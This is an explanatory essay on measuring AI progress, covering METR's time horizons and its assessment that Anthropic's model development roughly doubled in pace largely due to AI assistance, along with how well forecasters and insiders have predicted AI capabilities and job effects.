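METR is best known for another measure, the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in hours of human work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, from steps that take a programmer one second to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models.

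A model usually succeeds less often at longer tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that METR fits a curve to this decline to find the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Users who need more reliable results have to choose shorter tasks. If its success falls with length at a typical rate, a model with a four-hour time horizon might succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

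*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Those rates mean doubling every 3.6 months and every 7.6 months, respectively.

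The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, but they can't keep increasing that share forever. If the prediction is right, the faster growth was another temporary gain from a new method.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

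One estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

Other methods gave different results. The table shows several estimates of the recent pace divided by the earlier one.

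| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| AECI with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| AECI without them, as Anthropic published it for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |

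At 1.1, Anthropic would have made only about 13 months of normal progress in the past year, compared with almost three years at 2.9. The choice of method therefore makes the estimate more uncertain than the 95 percent interval suggests, particularly at the lower end. The interval covers only how precisely the scores determine the two slopes in one analysis, not the possibility that another analysis would be better.

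The estimate of 1.4 probably means that Anthropic sped up more than the industry as a whole. This may be partly because it was catching up. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique of AI forecasts by the technology writer Ramez Naam, attributes much of Anthropic's speed-up in the public record to its progress towards matching other companies' best models. A company that starts behind can copy methods that others have already shown to work. But METR did not have the same access to other developers, and if their best models are also unreleased, 1.4 may be too low for the industry.

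### Why unreleased models changed the picture

Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability rather than a take-off. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more capable family of models, scored well above the earlier trend in early 2026, and progress might then have continued at the old rate from that higher level.

Such a one-time jump can look like faster growth even though the underlying rate of progress has not changed. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year and then jump by 6 points halfway through a year. If an analyst fits a line that starts on the old trend at the beginning of that year, its slope will be nearly 22 points a year, or 1.45 times the old one.

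Later models can help distinguish a single jump from a change of pace. After a jump of 6 points, they would stay 6 points above the old trend. If the pace rose from 15 to 29 points a year, they would be 7 points above the old trend after six months and 14 after a year. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic had completed three unreleased models in time for METR's assessment, with training runs that ended between July and October. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump can't explain the scores once these models are included.

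A jump followed by somewhat faster growth still fits METR's graph well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redraws the graph with a large jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards that is 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased results come from the same underlying models as public releases, because their dates match. If so, the graph has fewer independent results than points.

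AECI can also miss the abilities that matter most for AI research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's analysis of a report Anthropic published in August, describes an unreleased system called Model 2 that is only 1.5 points ahead on the index, less than three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. Outsiders who followed only released models would not have known that Anthropic had a better research assistant.

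### What caused the speed-up?

METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. This is only a rough illustration, because AI and other resources may work better together than separately.

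By contrast, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found, according to Naam, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also hire more researchers or give them more computers for experiments. The two views conflict if such inputs explain much more than a fifth of the speed-up.

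Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal October polls on the messaging service Slack, those who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had reported gains half as large with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

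In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample, wording and limited choice of answers in a staff survey when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to similar questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. Models have improved greatly since, but people may still misjudge how much the models help.

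Ajeya Cotra takes the twelvefold estimate more seriously in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasons that researchers must have become much more than twice as productive for overall progress to double.

Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through better methods as well as more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

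Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of researchers' work multiplied by the square root of the computing power for experiments. To speed up discovery by her range of two to three times with the same computers, researchers therefore have to do four to nine times as much work. She raises this to perhaps ten times because researchers have already found many of the easiest improvements.

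The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that employees reported, but the match is weak support for either number. Cotra assumed that researchers' work and experiments matter equally, giving each a weight of 0.5. Under that assumption, researchers' work would have to increase about sixfold for discoveries to become 2.5 times as fast. The required increase would be less than fourfold if researchers' work had a weight of 0.7, and about 21-fold if it had a weight of 0.3.

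Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much even a smaller claim requires. It defines a fourfold productivity gain as one where a company would value its AI tools as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI. The speed-up would have to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. The author considered this very unlikely for the Mythos systems then in use, though Anthropic has since built stronger ones.

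### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied heavily on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks. His reason is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

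Outsiders can examine the AECI graph and propose other explanations, as dprkay did. They can't do the same for the estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up, because they can't see the reasons for it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to their models. Its independence makes its judgement more credible, but the public still has to trust that judgement.

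Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the secret evidence makes a stronger case than the public report. That may be true, since METR's staff saw the evidence and mostly concluded that progress had doubled. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. People who can't see the evidence should not assume it would settle the question.

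### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To declare that the threshold has been met, the company must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation, rather than extra compute or other resources, must also plausibly be the cause.

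Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

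Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public figures don't prove it. The central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, and a shift of half the difference between methods would put it clearly above or below two. The policy also compares the present rate with the fastest earlier rate, while METR used an average over an earlier period. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the fastest sustained rate was 20 percent above METR's baseline, the estimate would fall to about 1.6.

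The policy's threshold is easier to reach because it also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. Anthropic's private forecasts might therefore show that the threshold has been met before public scores do. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

### Faster progress wears out the tests

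Researchers would need years of comparable scores to show that a speed-up had lasted, but models now reach near-maximum scores on tests much sooner. Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025 and declared it saturated about 14 months later, in September 2026, because the best model had solved nearly every problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of published papers, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

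Time horizon estimates have the same problem. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

Faster progress leaves less time to build a replacement test. If the best model can do one-hour tasks and the hardest tasks in the current test take 16 hours, four doublings remain. Those take 28 months if horizons double every seven months, but only 16 months if they double every four. Harder tests also take longer to make. If METR wanted ten tasks that each took a month of skilled work, and had three people try each one, it would have to pay for 4,800 hours of work just to learn how long the tasks take.

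METR has developed another measure, the "expenditure horizon", that may remain useful for longer. It compares how much an AI system and a human expert have to spend to make the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had reduced the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further improvement of 1 percent cost them about $2,500.

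Six AI models then tried to improve an already fast version, with up to $10,000 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while two older models made no real improvement. The measure is useful because it tests AI research directly and has no maximum score. These small gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can replace researchers, but Anthropic's newest models did not take part, and AI can contribute more when assisting people than when working alone.

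People may also lose track of progress when tests change so often. In 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had become ordinary tools within months, which they thought made it harder to judge how quickly capabilities were growing. This is another case of a shifting baseline, though they did not test people's judgement.

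### Is growth already slowing?

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in early 2026 that METR's time horizons did not show exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the data and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. They presented the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a reliable forecast.

On the simplest S-curve, the inflection point comes at half the final limit, so a quantity that has passed it can at most double. Before Opus 4.6, METR's longest time-horizon estimate was about six hours. If growth had already passed the inflection point by then, the limit would be about 12 hours at most. Mythos Preview has since exceeded that, which counts against this particular curve, but growth could still level off at a much higher limit.

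Witkin criticises METR's measurements. The tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalise mistakes and involve no negotiation with other people or AI systems. He also thinks the sample of people used for the human baseline times was small and biased. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will replace workers.

These flaws make it hard to interpret a time horizon of 12 hours, but they don't by themselves explain why horizons grow faster than before, because the tasks were unrealistic in both 2023 and 2026. The growth could still be misleading if companies increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Scores on such problems would then improve faster than performance on ordinary work. AECI has the same weakness, and METR listed it as a reason its estimate might be too high. But METR also saw signs that AECI had sometimes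 understated growth in real-world effects.

### Tests and real work

Naam compared benchmark trends with records of how AI performs inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real work tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths predicted from ECI scores were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

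Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, predicted horizons would still be about three or four times too long. People at AI companies may also give models messier work than the tests contain, and difficulty with that work would be a real limitation of the models.

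A constant remaining gap would only delay the trend. Even a 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or a 20-month delay if horizons double every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. This evidence covers only a few months at one company. Employees may also have given the models harder jobs as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

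Naam's findings do not contradict METR's assessment. He used hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable records. METR also heard that Anthropic's researchers were working faster mainly because AI assisted them, and that fully autonomous work still played a smaller role. A researcher could save a great deal of time with an assistant that reliably completes 16-minute tasks, even if it usually fails at a week-long project. But if Naam is right, a high AECI score does not show that a model can take over such a project.

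### From a trend break to a take-off

Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks have probably risen faster since October 2025, although estimates range from barely faster to almost three times as fast. A take-off would also require the growth to last and to lead to further growth.

Whether AI development speeds itself up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose each year's worth of progress, measured at the original pace, makes further improvements 30 percent harder to find, but the better models make researchers 50 percent more effective. The same amount of progress then happens about 15 percent faster the next time, because 1.5/1.3 is about 1.15, and the pace keeps rising. If the models make researchers only 10 percent more effective, the pace falls by about 15 percent each time.

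METR did not find a bottleneck in computing power, data or new methods that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it has little confidence in that conclusion. The next models' scores will be a better test. If AECI scores keep rising at 29 points a year, Anthropic's best model in October 2027 should score about 14 points higher than it would at the old pace. Outsiders may learn the score late if Anthropic doesn't release the model.

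Revenue is not a reliable substitute for secret scores. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of the total, which can happen even if neither company grows faster than before.

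A lasting take-off at Anthropic would not speed up all of science equally. AI researchers can test many ideas on computers within hours or days, but drug trials take much longer. Better models might help scientists choose which drugs to test, but AECI does not measure how many of those drugs work.

The effect on society also depends on adoption, which in American firms has grown much more slowly than AI capabilities.

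## Do forecasters and insiders expect too little change or too much?

In November 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania distinguished between predicting that AI will get much better very fast and predicting that it will transform the world. He thought the first prediction had clearly come true, but he found the lack of disruption puzzling and asked, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" Testing his claim requires forecasts that named a quantity and a date.

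### Predicting test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI models would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the best model at the time solved about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 13 percent, but the result was 50 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57 percent and the result was about 68 percent. But they slightly overestimated how accurately image-recognition systems would classify pictures made to fool them, expecting 70 percent when the result was 67 percent.

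A larger group made similar mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

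More recent forecasts were often too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. His own figures from March 2025 were also too low, although critics had accused him of believing AI companies' hype.

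The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median forecasts from spring 2026 for the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time. At that time, the best model could complete tasks about 1.5 hours long at that success rate. The table's last two columns extrapolate each group's forecast for 2026, first in a straight line and then with a constant doubling time.

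| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast date for 8 hours | 8 hours on a straight line | 8 hours at a constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2029 | around the end of 2027 |

In the experts' median forecasts, the time horizon more than doubles in about eight months, then takes at least three years to grow by the same factor again, which is slower than linear growth. Exponential growth bias might explain some of this slowdown, but experts may also have expected companies to run short of chips or electricity. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no expert held both views.

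All three groups' forecasts for 2026 were too low. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of about four hours. METR published that result only in May, so many participants probably answered before it came out.

Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. In February 2026 their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later FRI reported that AI had caught up with them. In September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

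ForecastBench may make AI forecasting look more impressive than it is. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of 527 forecasters, including the best AI system and the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten that price. An AI system could therefore match superforecasters on those questions by staying close to the price. This objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup result, but that was a single contest.

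Other forecasters got 2025 about right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. Half of the participants already believed in rapid progress, expecting human-level AI by 2030. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Most of these results fit that claim, but some groups of experts were further off than others.

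### Predictions that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to program without human help and then becomes far more intelligent than people, all in 2027. The group later graded actual progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and then at about 75 percent in a later assessment. A development that the scenario puts two years after publication would take 37 months at the first pace and 32 at the second.

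The group had meanwhile moved its forecasts later. Isshiki (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, published on a Japanese technology site, that the group's December 2025 model gave May 2031 as the typical date for an AI that could replace human programmers and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki attributed the delay of about four years to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, which the earlier model had largely ignored. Kokotajlo pointed out that his own estimates were already later than 2027 when he published the scenario, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. Readers who treated 2027 as his central forecast therefore misunderstood him, although the scenario's title made that mistake easy.

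Between 2025 and July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus also moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later, to August 2028. The change may reflect the question's definition rather than greater doubt about AI in general. One system has to pass several unrelated tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, and AI companies have little reason to arrange them.

The same person can expect too much change one year and too little the next. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had seen fairly strong arguments that AI might complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025. Progress was much slower than that. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete half the time, had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared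 with 210 days historically. Growth had sped up, but he had thought a far larger jump was possible. The following year he underestimated how fast progress would be.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. By September 2026, the website had graded one of five settled predictions as correct, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It graded Elon Musk's prediction that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss.

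Todd and the website measure success differently. Todd says people would have done well to assume that whatever AI leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If something promised in six months takes 18, the website counts it as a miss, while Todd considers the forecast useful despite the delay. The website also picks the most prominent predictions, and five are too few to judge AI leaders in general.

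### Predictions about work

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Hinton later said that he had meant only the reading of images and had been wrong about the timing. Even if a program reads scans better than doctors do, a hospital may still need radiologists to discuss the results with colleagues and take responsibility for them, so a correct forecast about the program could still lead to bad career advice for medical students.

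Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produced. The website counts this as a miss too, although he said only that it might happen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code in 2025, but that didn't happen by his deadline either.

But even if Amodei had been right, programmers might not have become much more productive. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog quoted Greenblatt's guess that AI could write 90 percent of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive, because it lets people easily produce a lot of code with little value. The reader doubted this because good companies check code before they accept it. Counting lines of code can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't measure the code's value.

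Some people who expect rapid progress in AI do not expect society to change as quickly. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Once it can, he gives a 25 percent chance that it will actually be doing half of them in less than three years, and a 50 percent chance in less than ten. Together, his median estimates suggest that this will happen around the mid-2040s, though medians don't add exactly. For comparison, he says personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming useful for them.

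The lack of mass unemployment in 2026 is no surprise if Alexander is right. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt also saw no large and widespread effects on the labour market. He guessed that AI accounted for about 0.5 percent of US GDP, excluding investment. But he thought companies were hiring far fewer junior software engineers, perhaps mainly because they were unsure what AI would do next.

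Hanania's second claim therefore holds for Hinton's and Altman's predictions, whose dates have passed. It is also a fair complaint about people who never give a date, since no amount of waiting could prove them wrong. It doesn't yet apply to people who predicted large effects in the 2030s or 2040s.

A less dramatic forecast will soon be easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of new employees at the 15 top technology companies would have a year or less of experience in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expected the share to stay close to its present low level, and some experts named AI as a cause. If the share stays low, that will support the hiring forecast but won't show that AI was a cause.

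### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later the AI Futures Project drastically shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August the group had shortened its forecasts only slightly, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

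| Date | What the group forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI programs without help and becomes superintelligent (scenario) | 2027 |
| December 2025 | AI replaces human programmers | May 2031 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo's forecast) | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the forecasters) | probably in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the dates are less comparable than the table suggests. But the November revision was large. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Their most aggressive forecast in August had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

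They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. A linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth was slower in the remaining runs. These results depend on the same METR report to different degrees, so their agreement is weaker support than if the methods used separate evidence.

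According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In April he put the current figure at 1.15 or 1.2, well below the 1.6-fold gain he saw in engineering, which is only one part of AI research. His estimate for April could have been accurate even if he underestimated what would happen by autumn.

### Good updating or late updating?

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the revisions look like people "fixing their failure to update previously". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had already said enough about their pace for outsiders to expect METR's result. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. On this view, anyone who made a large revision in November had misjudged the earlier evidence.

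But a large revision can be correct if the new evidence is surprising enough. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to the view that AI research has begun to accelerate itself. The forecaster thinks a measured speed-up of 1.7 would have a 50 percent chance if that view is right and a 2 percent chance if it is wrong. After seeing such a result, the probability should be:

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 74 percent

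The forecaster should move from 10 to 74 percent after one report, even though they had neglected nothing. If the measurement is less reliable, and a result this large would appear 15 percent of the time even without self-acceleration, they should move only to 27 percent. METR's estimate was uncertain and most of its best evidence is secret, so the correct revision depends heavily on how much someone trusts METR's judgement. But when an independent group confirms a company's claim, the confirmation is new evidence even if the claim is old.

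Repeated mistakes in the same direction are harder to excuse, because someone who keeps having to raise their forecasts could have raised them before the next result arrived. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at 50 percent success would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). It may never be possible to score the new forecast, because METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

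The AI Futures Project does not fit this pattern, because in 2025 it moved its forecast dates later and in 2026 it moved them earlier. That is evidence against a fixed bias, though forecasters who revise in both directions may be giving too much weight to the latest news. Mowshowitz himself thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

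Forecasters can make their revisions easier to judge by saying beforehand what would change their minds. In April, Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog that if he came to believe AI helped Anthropic's staff as much as working four times as fast would, his median estimate of the wait for an AI that could replace programmers would fall from four years to about 1.3. He tentatively chose these numbers before METR's report, so he could not have fitted them to its result.

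New evidence should also be able to push forecasts later. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's own use of AI in research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to the one METR had emphasised. OpenAI may be a different case from Anthropic, but someone who sharply shortened their timelines because of Anthropic should lengthen them at least a little because of OpenAI.

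Mother Jones also notes how small the group of alarmed experts is. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Christiano sees a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. Many of these people talk to one another and read the same METR report. If ten of them shorten their forecasts because of it, outsiders learn much less than they would from ten separate investigations. Christiano's forecast will also be hard to score, because "a reasonable chance" could mean 5 or 40 percent.

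### What insiders see and what they gain

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, who had spent six years building an AI start-up and investing in others, posted an essay called *Something Big Is Happening*. It had 82 million views on X by the time *Something Big Is Happening For Sure* (Twyman) reprinted it in full. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when most people were still ignoring the coronavirus. He wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his job, because he could describe an app, leave for four hours and return to a finished product.

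He expected people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience soon. He wrote that the builders of AI systems were saying one to five years, and that he thought less was more likely. The boldest reading of this is less than one year, which means before February 2027. Nine months after the essay, there was no sign of widespread displacement in US employment figures, although young workers in some occupations exposed to AI were doing worse.

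Shumer's essay has the strengths and weaknesses of an insider's report. He used the best paid tools every day, while many sceptics had tried only free versions, which he said were more than a year behind. But the two models that impressed him most had come out on 5 February, so he had used them for less than a week. He also worked in software, where running a program quickly reveals many of its faults, whereas a lawyer may not learn of a flaw in a contract until years after it is signed.

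The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, replied that Shumer had given no data showing that the new systems could build complex apps reliably. He also objected to Shumer's use of METR's time horizons, which usually refer to tasks that AI completes only half the time. Marcus was right that one person's good results over a week could not support a forecast for office work in general. But Shumer's account of his own work could still be accurate without that data.

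Shumer had investments in AI, and many employees of AI companies hold shares in their employers, so they profit if investors believe that AI will soon do most work. The company leaders' forecasts were still fairly accurate in Todd's comparison. Their critics can have interests too. Mother Jones, for example, disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

Independent evaluators can also have ties to the companies. One co-author of METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones. METR disclosed the offer and now requires staff in that position to withdraw. It said none of its employees held shares in Anthropic, but it had acknowledged in May that some had strong social ties to people at AI companies.

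Even people with nothing to sell may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey, people who use AI in their work typically thought it made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, programmers in METR's experiment thought AI made them faster but worked more slowly with it. The groups and measures differ, but the comparison is a reason to doubt the higher figures.

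Being close to the technology can also make people underestimate it. Isshiki, who had followed AI research for years, thought the excitement about ChatGPT in 2022 was exaggerated because it seemed like an extension of methods he already knew. He soon decided it had been a turning point. His knowledge of how ChatGPT worked had not helped him predict how many people would want to use it.

### The public and the experts

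The public expects slower technical progress than experts do. In FRI's 2026 survey, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the median expert did. But the public is more worried about jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of AI experts.

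These views can be consistent. Someone may think that AI can threaten a job without being able to complete a day-long task, or that employers will use it even when it works badly. Experts may expect new jobs to replace the old ones, or may underestimate the harm because their own jobs seem safe. Nobody can check the 20-year forecasts yet, so the difference doesn't show which group is mistaken about society.

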